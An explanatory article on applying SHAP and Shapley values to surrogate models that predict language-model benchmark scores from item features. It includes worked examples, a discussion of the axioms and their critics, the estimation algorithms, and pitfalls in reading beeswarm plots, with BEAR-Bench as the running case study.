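# Using SHAP to explain which task properties make language models fail on benchmarks

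## What is being explained: benchmark items, their properties and a model of the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, puzzles or tasks that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. The result is usually one number, the share of items the model got right. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a method that explains a statistical model's prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs. Researchers use SHAP with benchmark results to find which properties of the items are associated with failure.

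A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show which items it will fail or why. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure gives no basis for estimating whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy. About a fifth of the answers were wrong, and the average would be the same whether the model struggled with long algebra or with geometry. A SHAP analysis of failures needs a record of each item, response and score. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces such a record, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. The paper's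 accompanying repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

### From items to attributions

*BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to one benchmark of 1,000 items. Each item is a page from a business or scientific document in English or Russian, with a question that takes several steps to answer.

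1. A language model answers the items. Sixteen models received the page image and the question, with no examples or hints.
2. Each answer gets a score. GPT-4o compared it with the reference answer and returned a verdict of true or false. Human checkers agreed with 198 of 200 sampled verdicts.
3. Researchers describe each item by task features, meaning measurable properties of the item. BEAR-Bench has nine: domain, language, question length, reference-answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and whether the page contains figures, diagrams, equations or code.
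4. A surrogate model learns to predict the score from the task features. Chubarova and colleagues fitted one logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to each language model's results. From this point on the pages and questions are gone, and only nine numbers per item remain.
5. SHAP divides each of the surrogate's predictions among the features. Averaged in size over all items and all sixteen regressions, domain and language came out on top, followed by reference-answer length and the presence of figures.

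The language model, which reads a dense page of text and charts, has little in common with the surrogate, a regression that computes a weighted sum with ten adjustable numbers. SHAP explains the surrogate. If it gives a large share to Russian, the regression's predictions change a good deal depending on whether an item is in Russian. How far this applies to the language model depends on how closely the regression tracks that model's successes and failures.

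Some papers state this limit. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fits random forests (averages of many decision trees) to essay scores from the language model DeBERTa. It describes its results as "surrogate feature importance, not direct feature weights within DeBERTa". *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reason after a hallucination, ranks 24 properties of its prompts and puts total length first, with 20.75% of the attribution. It adds that the SHAP values describe only the fitted predictor.

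Chubarova and colleagues compared regressions for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and found that longer questions went with failure in the smallest, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and with success in the 27-billion one. This difference in coefficients describes which items each model gets right. They conclude that small and large models pay attention to different parts of what they are given, but the regressions don't measure what either model attended to.

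Several papers call the surrogate a proxy model, and Zhou and colleagues use "assessor" for any model that predicts another system's score item by item.

### Where task features come from

SHAP can assign credit only to properties that somebody has measured, so choosing the features is the most important step.

The easiest features to compute are counts, such as question length in BEAR-Bench. Anyone can reproduce a count exactly, but it may not carry much information. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to forecast the difficulty of 5,230 tasks for AI agents from information available before any agent attempts them. Their baseline used the length of each task's full description, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.086 with actual difficulty, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

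Other features come from the reference solution, such as the length of the correct answer. BEAR-Bench's annotators had to keep answers as short as possible, so a long reference answer probably means the question asks for several things at once. The judge's instructions count an incomplete list as wrong, so reference-answer length may reflect strict marking as much as hard reasoning. Some features can be known exactly when a program generates the items. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had one language model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from the words. Their program fixed the number of operators and the depth of nesting in advance, so those features contain no measurement error.

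Human results are a third source of item properties. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, used the share of people who finish a programming exercise after starting it. A feature like this usually predicts well because it combines everything that makes an exercise hard, but for the same reason it explains little. A surrogate that relies on it shows that the model does worse on exercises people find hard, but not what makes those exercises hard.

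Finally, people or language models can label the items. BEAR-Bench has step counts for 940 of its 1,000 items, estimated by the annotators. Chubarova and colleagues treat these counts as coarse metadata because annotators split up a task in different ways. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each with a scale from 0 to "5 or above" for how much an item demands one thing, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items, producing 289,944 labels, far more than a team of experts could write.

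When a model labels the benchmark items, it matters whether people checked the labels, because any remaining errors affect the SHAP values for properties such as "contains figures". In BEAR-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 3,000 page images, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labelled the full collection of about 66,000 pages. According to the paper's main text, annotators re-verified the labels, but under the instructions in its appendix they did not need to check the content markup.

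### AUC, R² and log-odds

These studies regularly use AUC and R², which measure how well the surrogate predicts, and log-odds, the scale on which many surrogates add up their terms.

AUC applies when each answer is scored right or wrong. It is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the language model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUCs of the BEAR-Bench regressions range from about 0.58 to 0.72, so the weakest regression misorders about 42% of such pairs.

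Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUC when one outcome dominates. In Suau and colleagues' experiment, pairs drawn from the twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, recovered the original expression 9.4% of the time on average. A surrogate that always predicted failure would be right about 90% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it ranks no case above any other.

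AUC can also be misleading when a data set pools several language models. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a predictor that is given the agent's identity can rank many pairs correctly without any information about the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer assigned the same difficulty to every task in their collection and still obtained an AUC of 0.715. Suau and colleagues gave their surrogate the sizes of the language models, so an AUC computed for it would partly reflect which model attempted each task. The BEAR-Bench regressions avoid this problem because each covers a single model, so a constant prediction would get an AUC of 0.5.

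R² applies when the score is a number on a scale. It compares the surrogate's squared errors with those from predicting the average every time. A value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than the average, and 1 means it makes no errors. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.73 for a surrogate in a study of automated essay grading, so the surrogate's squared errors total 27% of those from predicting the average.

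Log-odds are a way of rewriting a probability *p*:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, an even chance becomes 0, a 75% chance about 1.1, and a 95% chance about 2.9. The conversion lets contributions from several features be added together, which does not simply work with probabilities because they must stay between 0 and 1. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total back into a probability.

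The drawback of using log-odds is that a contribution does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. In BEAR-Bench, the coefficient for reference-answer length averages −0.456 per standard deviation across the 13 regressions that were fitted successfully. If an item has a 50% predicted chance of success, making its reference answer one standard deviation longer, with its other properties held constant, lowers that chance to 39%. For an item that starts at 95%, the same change lowers it only to 92%.

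### Analyses that look similar

Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, can also explain a language model directly, by dividing the credit among the words of one prompt. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked language models to choose between a $200 flight of five hours and a $350 flight of two. He replaced words with placeholders in many combinations and recorded how the log-odds of the answer "A" changed. This method needs no surrogate, because the language model itself runs on every altered prompt. For Muse Glimmer, the prices and travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, and the most influential single piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

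This takes tens of thousands of runs for a prompt of about fifty words. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses another problem. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same partial prompt can produce different results on different runs, and the shares may then not add up to the total. Storing and reusing the first result for each partial prompt guarantees that they do.

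Barbero Jiménez gave two reasons in 2024 for building a surrogate instead. He was studying a closed model and would have had to pay for every call. He also argued that explaining programming skill in terms of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, would be "of little use". The second reason seems stronger because it does not depend on prices. The thirtieth word of one exercise has no counterpart in the next, so word-level shares do not combine into a statement about a benchmark unless every prompt follows the same template. Properties such as length or number of steps can be compared across items because every item has them.

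*Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) is harder to classify because it uses SHAP to explain predictions of LeetCode's difficulty labels rather than language model scores. It trains a surrogate-like model with LightGBM (a program that combines many small decision trees) to predict whether the programming practice site labels a problem Easy, Medium or Hard. The data cover 1,825 problems, and maximum input size and the acceptance rate of submissions are near the top of the SHAP ranking. Since the target doesn't include any language model's success or failure, the SHAP values describe only what goes with LeetCode's difficulty labels.

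The study also tested a language model, GPT-4o, on predicting the labels. It got 37.75% right, against 86% for LightGBM. Tabib and Deedar write that GPT-4o often overlooks the numeric cues, but they had removed those numbers or replaced them with paraphrases in the text they gave it, so the comparison cannot show that it would overlook them. One could use the same data to analyse GPT-4o's failures by treating each labelling task as a benchmark item, scoring GPT-4o's label as right or wrong, and training a surrogate model on those scores. But Tabib and Deedar applied SHAP only to the LightGBM model.

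In other studies the target is a language model's performance, but most of the features describe something other than the task. Baumartz and colleagues measured how well a group of human essay graders agrees after a language model replaces one of them. Their surrogate has 33 features, including the language model's size and family, the type of prompt and the number of tokens processed. A few features describe the task and the grading criterion. SHAP gives the most weight to model size and token counts. This result helps someone choose a model and a prompt, but it is little help in identifying which essays or criteria lower agreement.

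Many surrogates mix the two kinds of feature. In the one by Suau and colleagues, the sizes of the two language models account for 57.0% of the attribution. The share of arithmetic words in the word problem, which a language model wrote, accounts for another 19.5%. The true task features, which are depth, operator count and the direction of branching, account for 21.6%. Size explains so much because the twelve models in the analysis range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In a surrogate fitted to a single pair of models, size would be constant and get a SHAP value of zero, so the other features would share all of the attribution. The 21.6% therefore does not measure how important task structure is for any given model.

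## The Shapley value and its calculation for one benchmark item

SHAP divides a prediction among the input features using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to know how much taking part in a game is worth to a player when the players cooperate and share the proceeds.

The rule's only input is a list of the amounts v(S) that each group of players S, called a coalition, can secure without the others. One example in Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, is a market for gloves, where a matched pair brings $1 and a single glove brings nothing. Suppose one player owns a left glove and two players own a right glove each. They enter a room one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the amount their arrival adds. The left-glove owner adds $1 in the four of six possible orders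 where someone else is already there. Each right-glove owner adds $1 in only one order, when they arrive straight after the left-glove owner. Averaged over the six orders, the scarce left glove is worth about 67 cents and each right glove about 17 cents.

That average is the Shapley value. As a formula for player i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

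N is the set of all n players, and the term in square brackets is what player i adds to the coalition S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players who come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after, out of n! orders.

### Four conditions with one solution

Many other rules could divide the proceeds. Shapley's argument for his own was that it is the only one to meet a short list of conditions, which textbooks now usually give as four:

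- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what they all produce together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, their values in the combined game are the sums of their values in the separate ones.

Shapley himself had three conditions, because his version of efficiency already covered null players, as Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* shows.

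A short proof shows that only one rule meets these conditions. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each group T, which pay a fixed amount (possibly negative) if all of T is present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the fixed amount. By additivity, each player's share in the original game must be the sum of their shares in the simple games.

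### From players to task features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the features behind a prediction as players in a game. Existing methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. This fails on "1 OR 1", an expression that is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If we hide either input, the expression is still certain to be true, so neither input gets credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead hid every combination of inputs. With both hidden, the chance that the expression is true is 3/4, and learning either input raises it to 1. The Shapley formula divides this increase of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

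Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six explanation methods all express a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They argued that only the Shapley value gives numbers of this form with three properties, and named the result SHAP. The first property, local accuracy, means that the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction. The second, missingness, means that an absent feature gets zero. The third, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, that feature's number does not fall.

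Lundberg and Lee also wrongly claimed that these properties make symmetry redundant. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample using a product of three variables, all equal to 1. A rule can satisfy all three properties and still give the third variable all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each variable a third. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proved the theorem with symmetry restored. The correction doesn't affect any published SHAP values, because the formula was already symmetric.

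A larger difficulty is that a surrogate model is not a game. Employees can turn up for work without their colleagues, but a regression with nine features needs nine numbers. Somebody has to decide what the surrogate predicts when only some of the features are known, and this rule is the value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based explanation. The most common rule keeps the known features at the item's own values, fills in the others from a collection of items, and averages the predictions:

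$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Here f is the surrogate, x is the item to explain, and S is the set of known features. The background data B contains the items that supply values for the unknown features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that B is often a moderate number of rows from the training or test data. If no feature is known, v is the average prediction over B, and the SHAP values together account for the difference between the prediction for x and that average. This version is called interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP takes the unknown values only from items that resemble x, and the two versions give the same SHAP values when the features are independent.

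### A long and deep puzzle

Suppose a benchmark consists of puzzles with two yes/no features, long and deep. Each is true of half the puzzles, and they are independent, so a quarter of the puzzles are both. A surrogate predicts a success rate of 0.9 for puzzles that are neither, 0.8 for those that are only long, 0.6 for those that are only deep, and 0.2 for those that are both. With the whole benchmark as background data, the value function for a long and deep puzzle is:

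- nothing known: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.625
- length known: (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5
- depth known: (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4
- both known: 0.2

Length and depth can come in two orders. If length comes first, it lowers the prediction from 0.625 to 0.5, a contribution of −0.125. If it comes after depth, it lowers the prediction from 0.4 to 0.2, a contribution of −0.2. The average, −0.1625, is the SHAP value of length. Depth contributes −0.225 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.2625. The two SHAP values sum to −0.425, the change in the prediction from 0.625 to 0.2.

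Length lowers the prediction more once we know that the puzzle is deep. Its contribution is then −0.2 instead of −0.125, and the difference of −0.075 is the interaction between the two features. Each feature gets half of it, so length's SHAP value is its separate effect of −0.125 plus −0.0375, and depth's is −0.225 plus −0.0375. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the equal split on the grounds that the interaction would not exist without both features. This is a reasonable convention, but it isn't derived from any property of the puzzles.

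The same calculation for the other puzzles gives this table:

| Puzzle | Predicted success | SHAP value of length | SHAP value of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and shallow | 0.9 | +0.0875 | +0.1875 |
| Long and shallow | 0.8 | −0.0875 | +0.2625 |
| Short and deep | 0.6 | +0.1625 | −0.1875 |
| Long and deep | 0.2 | −0.1625 | −0.2625 |

The SHAP value for being long is −0.0875 in a shallow puzzle and −0.1625 in a deep one. A single SHAP value does not show how much of it comes from an interaction, but SHAP interaction values separate the parts. For the long and deep puzzle, they are −0.125 for length alone, −0.225 for depth alone and −0.075 for the pair, which software usually prints as two halves in a square table. This makes the explanation longer, since nine features already make 36 pairs. Effects that depend on three or more features together are still included in the pair values. Enouen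 and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that ordinary SHAP values cannot distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that duplicate each other. They suggest fitting a model that only adds up separate effects of the features, and being wary of the SHAP values if this model predicts clearly worse than the original.

Shapley values depend on the background data as much as on the formula. With only short and shallow puzzles as background, the starting point is 0.9, and the same long and deep puzzle gets −0.25 for length and −0.45 for depth. With only deep puzzles as background, length gets −0.2 and depth gets zero, because the puzzle no longer differs from the background in depth. Each set of values is correct for its own background. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore advises analysts to state the comparison first, for example by asking why a loan application scored low compared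 with those the bank accepted. The default comparison is with the average prediction, which can be odd. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) observe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there may be no case whose prediction equals the average. Here the average is 0.625, and no puzzle has that predicted success rate.

A SHAP value can differ from how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. The surrogate predicts 0.6 for a short and deep puzzle, so shortening the long and deep one would raise its prediction by 0.4. The SHAP value of length is less than half that size, because it is measured against a background in which half the puzzles are long, and its average includes cases where depth is unknown. A positive SHAP value also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues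 give the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the SHAP value is +2, but the function is at its peak, so any change in x lowers it.

### What the conditions mean for task features

Efficiency guarantees that the shares account for the whole prediction, but not that the prediction is right. If the language model fails a short and shallow puzzle, the table still shows two positive contributions, because SHAP explains the surrogate's prediction of 0.9, which was wrong for that puzzle.

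Symmetry gives equal credit to two task features that move the prediction equally in every combination, even if one of them, such as the number of steps, seems closer to what makes a puzzle hard. The null-player condition gives zero credit to a feature that never changes the value function. In interventional SHAP this includes every feature that the surrogate ignores, but in conditional SHAP an ignored feature can still get credit if it is correlated with one that the surrogate uses. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction because the conditions always hold for the game the analyst defines, but not necessarily for the model.

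Critics find additivity the hardest condition to justify. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no special meaning here, and quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, the Shapley value is no longer unique. They also show its effect when features multiply. Suppose a surrogate's output is the product of length and depth, each measured in standard deviations from its average and independent of the other. An item at 3 for length and 0.1 for depth has an output of 0.3, and each feature gets 0.15. In one sense this is fair, since the output would be zero if either feature were average. But the equal shares don't reflect that a small change in depth would move the output thirty times as far as the same change in length.

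*Feature Importance* (2023) questions additivity more broadly, arguing that importance need not add up when features interact. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats none of the conditions as absolutely necessary. A different set of conditions uniquely determines another method, integrated gradients.

Defenders mostly reply by comparing the Shapley value with the alternatives. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), removing one feature at a time can give almost no credit to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. The Banzhaf value, a related rule that weights all coalitions equally, avoids this problem, but its shares do not generally add up to the prediction. The Shapley value avoids the problem and its shares do add up, so the paper calls it the most complete explanation. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary if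 the shares are to mean anything for a model that is a plain sum. They construct a rule that meets the other conditions but not additivity, and in such a model it gives the same credit to every feature that has any effect. The additivity condition can also be weakened, since Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it only has to hold among games formed by leaving players out of the one in question.

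The defence of additivity seems good for surrogate models, because many of them are sums. A random forest averages its trees, and additivity means that the forest's SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. The defence is weaker for interactions. Because only the Shapley value meets all the conditions, anyone who accepts them must split the −0.075 interaction equally between length and depth, but a researcher who wants to know why long, deep puzzles are so hard learns more from seeing it separately.

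### The linear formula, TreeSHAP and sampling

The example needed four values of v. With n features, the calculation needs 2ⁿ values, which is 512 for nine features and almost 17 million for 24. Software avoids computing them all by using a method that depends on the surrogate.

In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whichever features are already known. Learning that feature i has the value xᵢ replaces its average with xᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. Every contribution in the Shapley formula is then identical, and so is their average:

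$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

βᵢ is the coefficient and x̄ᵢ the feature's average in the background data. In the BEAR-Bench regressions, where the average coefficient for reference-answer length was −0.456 per standard deviation, an item whose reference answer is two standard deviations longer than average gets −0.912. An item of exactly average length gets zero, however large the coefficient. Subtracting the average also removes an arbitrary choice. If the contribution were just βᵢxᵢ, an English item would get zero for language when the data mark Russian as 1, and something else when they mark English as 1. With the average subtracted, both codings give the same share.

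TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), calculates SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A decision tree tests an item's features one at a time and ends in a prediction. To find v(S), the original algorithm follows the item's own branch when the tested feature is known. When the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training items that went each way. In a tree that tests length and then depth, if we know only that a puzzle is long, the algorithm takes the long branch and averages 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the 0.5 calculated above. TreeSHAP tracks all the coalitions together as it moves through the tree, so the work no longer doubles with every added feature.

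*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this branch-weighting rule estimates neither interventional nor conditional SHAP, even with very large data sets, and that two trees with identical predictions can get different SHAP values. This can happen when the trees split on the features in a different order. Suppose the four puzzle predictions stay the same, and half the puzzles are still long and half deep, but 80% of deep puzzles are long and 80% of long puzzles are deep. For a long and deep puzzle, a tree that splits on length first gives −0.23 to length and −0.15 to depth, while one that splits on depth first gives −0.08 to length and −0.30 to depth. So which feature matters more depends on the tree, even though both trees make the same prediction for every puzzle. A newer version of TreeSHAP avoids this problem by filling in unknown features from background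 data, as in the formula for v above. A paper that reports TreeSHAP results should therefore name the version.

For any other surrogate, SHAP software can estimate the values by sampling, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. It draws a random background item and a random order of the features, then replaces the background item's features one by one with those of the item being explained. Each change in the prediction counts towards the feature just replaced. If the background item is a short and shallow puzzle and length is replaced first, the prediction goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.2, so length gets −0.1 and depth gets −0.6. Averaging these changes over the four kinds of background puzzle and both orders gives exactly −0.1625 for length and −0.2625 for depth. With many features, the software can try only some of the combinations, so the results have random error, which *The Explanation Game* urges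 analysts to report.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, computes the same values with a weighted regression on coalitions. The regression's inputs record which features are known, its target is v(S), and its fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. With nine features, a coalition of one feature has 35 times the weight of a coalition of four. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than direct sampling to reach similar accuracy.

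All these methods can create items that could not exist. For example, topic often enters a surrogate as several yes/no columns, and filling them in separately can produce a question with two topics or none. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) addresses the same problem, for prompts that could contain at most one of seven instructions, by changing the weights in the Shapley formula to account for the combinations that can occur. For topic, it is simpler to treat all the columns as one player.

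### Contributions in log-odds

Most boosted trees, such as those that LightGBM builds, add up their terms in log-odds, as logistic regressions do, so the SHAP values of both are usually in log-odds. Like the BEAR-Bench coefficients, these values do not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. A contribution of −1 lowers an item's chance of success from 67.5% to about 43%, but from 97.3% only to about 93%, and both contributions look identical in a plot.

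We also can't convert the contributions to percentage points one at a time, because only their total has a definite size in percentage points. If two features each contribute −1 to an item that starts at 97.3%, whichever we count first lowers the percentage by about four points, and the other lowers it by about ten.

The choice of scale also changes how the total is divided between length and depth. In log-odds, the Shapley values for the long and deep puzzle are −0.77 for length and −1.26 for depth, and the interaction shrinks from 18% of the total to 12%. The starting point of 0.65 converts to a probability of 66%, although the average prediction is 62.5%, because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities.

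An analyst can avoid the conversion by applying SHAP to the predicted probability, as in the worked example. The contributions are then in percentage points and are added to the true average, but the linear formula no longer applies to a logistic regression. Each feature's contribution depends on the item's other features, even if the surrogate has no interactions in log-odds.

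## Reading a beeswarm plot of task features

A SHAP analysis of a benchmark produces one number for every feature of every item, so 1,000 items with nine features give 9,000 numbers. A beeswarm plot shows all of them in one picture.

### Rows, dots, colours and thickness

SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot* explains the layout. The plot has one row per feature, and each row has one dot per item. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value of that feature for that item. Its colour shows the feature's value, by default from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many items have similar SHAP values. The rows run from the highest mean absolute SHAP value (the average size of a feature's SHAP values, ignoring sign) to the lowest, and the plot shows at most ten rows by default.

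If the surrogate predicts success, dots to the right of zero mark items where the feature raised the predicted chance of success. Some surrogates predict failure instead, which reverses the meaning, so it helps to check the target first.

In a beeswarm plot of the worked example's puzzles, depth would have the top row because its SHAP values average 0.225 in size, compared with 0.125 for length. In the length row, the blue dots for short puzzles would be at +0.0875 and +0.1625, and the red dots for long ones at −0.0875 and −0.1625. Red on the left and blue on the right means that higher feature values go with lower predictions. The red dots are in two places because length matters more in deep puzzles. In interventional SHAP, dots of exactly the same colour can spread out only if the feature interacts with another one, but the plot doesn't show which.

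A bulge in a row shows where most of that row's items lie, but its thickness can't be used to compare the number of items between rows. shapiq, a software package that adapted its beeswarm plot from SHAP's, divides the range of each row into 100 bins and stacks the dots in each bin alternately above and below the centre, so a dot's height within its row has no meaning. It then scales every row to the same height, so a bulge in one row can contain far more items than an equally thick bulge in another.

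In the same code, the colour scale runs from the lowest value of the feature to the highest. One extremely long question can therefore make all the others look blue, even if their lengths differ by a factor of ten.

A violin plot replaces the dots with a smooth outline. SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* recommends dots because they show the data exactly, while smoothing can hide detail. The violin plot also colours each region by the average feature value there. If very short and very long questions have the same SHAP value, their region gets the colour of a medium-length question.

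### Bar charts, waterfalls and dependence plots

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values keeps only the order of the beeswarm plot's rows. For the puzzles, it would show that depth matters more than length, but not whether long puzzles are harder or easier.

The loss of direction matters in BEAR-Bench, where Chubarova and colleagues published a bar chart averaged over their sixteen regressions. The bar for domain, which records whether a page is scientific or from business, is one of the two highest, but it combines models that do worse on science with models that do better on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79.5% of the business questions and 70.1% of the scientific ones correctly, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered 18.3% and 33.4%, respectively.

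A waterfall plot explains a single prediction. As SHAP's *waterfall plot* describes, the plot starts at the bottom with the average prediction, and each row moves the total left or right by one feature's SHAP value until it reaches that item's prediction. For the long and deep puzzle, the plot would start at 0.625, move left by 0.1625 for length and 0.2625 for depth, and end at 0.2. SHAP groups the smallest rows together and sorts the rest by the size of their SHAP values for that item, so the order can change between items.

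A single waterfall plot doesn't show how a feature's contribution changes with its value. The SHAP documentation illustrates this with a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 greatly lowers the predicted chance of this, which is odd because a gain is income. The documentation then plots each person's SHAP value for capital gain against the size of their gain. Low gains lower the prediction more than no gain does, though the plot doesn't show why.

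A dependence plot shows one feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. This makes any bend or threshold in the relationship visible, but covering all 54 features takes 54 plots.

### The case against the beeswarm plot

Enouen and Liu argue that the beeswarm plot loses too much of this information. It flattens the curve of each dependence plot onto a line and shows the feature's value only by colour, which people cannot read precisely. Curves that rise and fall lose the most information.

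Suppose a language model does best on questions of medium length. Short and long questions then both get negative SHAP values, so their blue and red dots overlap on the left of the row, while the purple dots for medium questions lie on the right. The reader can tell that the relationship is nonlinear, but not which length is best or how quickly performance drops on either side of it.

They also object to the colours. A scale from blue through a neutral middle to red suits a quantity with a natural zero, such as the SHAP value. Waterfall plots use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. In a beeswarm plot, red and blue stand for high and low values of the feature, so red can mean that a question is long, whereas in a waterfall plot it means that a feature raises the prediction.

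Enouen and Liu prefer to look at the curves themselves, but for readers who don't want to inspect every curve, they suggest removing the colour or reporting only the variance of each feature's SHAP values. Removing the colour seems a bad choice for task features, because the plot would no longer show whether long questions go with success or failure. A light-to-dark scale, which they also mention as the right kind for such values, avoids the confusion and still shows the direction. SHAP's plotting function accepts any colour scale, so the change takes one line of code.

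Even the curves can mislead when features interact. In Enouen and Liu's example, hourly demand for rental bicycles follows one daily pattern on workdays and another at weekends. A dependence plot for the hour shows both patterns but mixes them with the effects of other features. On these data, a model that only added up the separate effects of features had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for a neural network that could also use combinations of features.

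How much information the flattening loses depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate is linear, each row is the distribution of the feature, shifted and stretched, so colour and position carry the same information. A beeswarm plot of a BEAR-Bench regression would therefore lose nothing, but it couldn't reveal a curve that the regression had missed. Chubarova and colleagues found that the accuracy of several proprietary models does not rise or fall steadily with the number of reasoning steps. The SHAP values for step count would still run evenly from blue to red, because the regression is linear.

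### Mean absolute SHAP mixes effect with frequency

The order of the rows looks like a ranking of how strongly each feature affects success. It also depends on how often the feature varies. Take a yes/no feature that is present in a share p of the items and has coefficient β in a linear surrogate. Its average value is p, so an item that has the feature gets a SHAP value of β(1 − p), and an item without it gets −βp. Averaging the sizes over all items gives:

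$$p\cdot|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot|\beta|\,p = 2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

A feature present in half the items scores 0.5|β|. A feature with the same coefficient that is present in only 0.5% of items scores about 0.01|β|, one-fiftieth as much. Both features have the same effect on an item that has them, but the rare one would appear near the bottom of the plot or not at all.

SHAP's documentation notes that the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and it offers ordering by largest absolute SHAP value as an alternative. That order puts the rare feature first, with 0.995|β| against 0.5|β|, but it also lets a single unusual item decide a feature's rank. The variance that Enouen and Liu propose doesn't help, because it equals p(1 − p)β² here, which is also fifty times smaller for the rare feature.

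In BEAR-Bench, the feature for code has this problem because only about five of the 1,000 pages contain any. Chubarova and colleagues describe its mean absolute SHAP as negligible and attribute this to its rarity. Their coefficients are per standard deviation, which also makes rare features look weak. When converted to the effect of having the property, the average coefficient is about −0.21 in log-odds for code and about −0.34 for figures, which appear on 359 pages. The estimated effect of code is therefore more than half that of figures, but these coefficients imply that its mean absolute SHAP is about 74 times smaller.

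Five pages with code are too few to show whether code makes pages harder. The coefficient for code was not statistically significant in any of the 13 regressions that the team fitted successfully, and the other three failed mainly because of this feature. If a language model fails all five pages with code, a more negative coefficient always fits the data better, so no finite value is best. A model can easily fail all five by chance. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, one of the three models whose regressions failed, answered 14.3% of all items correctly, and at that rate it would miss all five pages about 46% of the time even if code made no difference. The low bar for code means that the benchmark has too few such pages to measure its effect.

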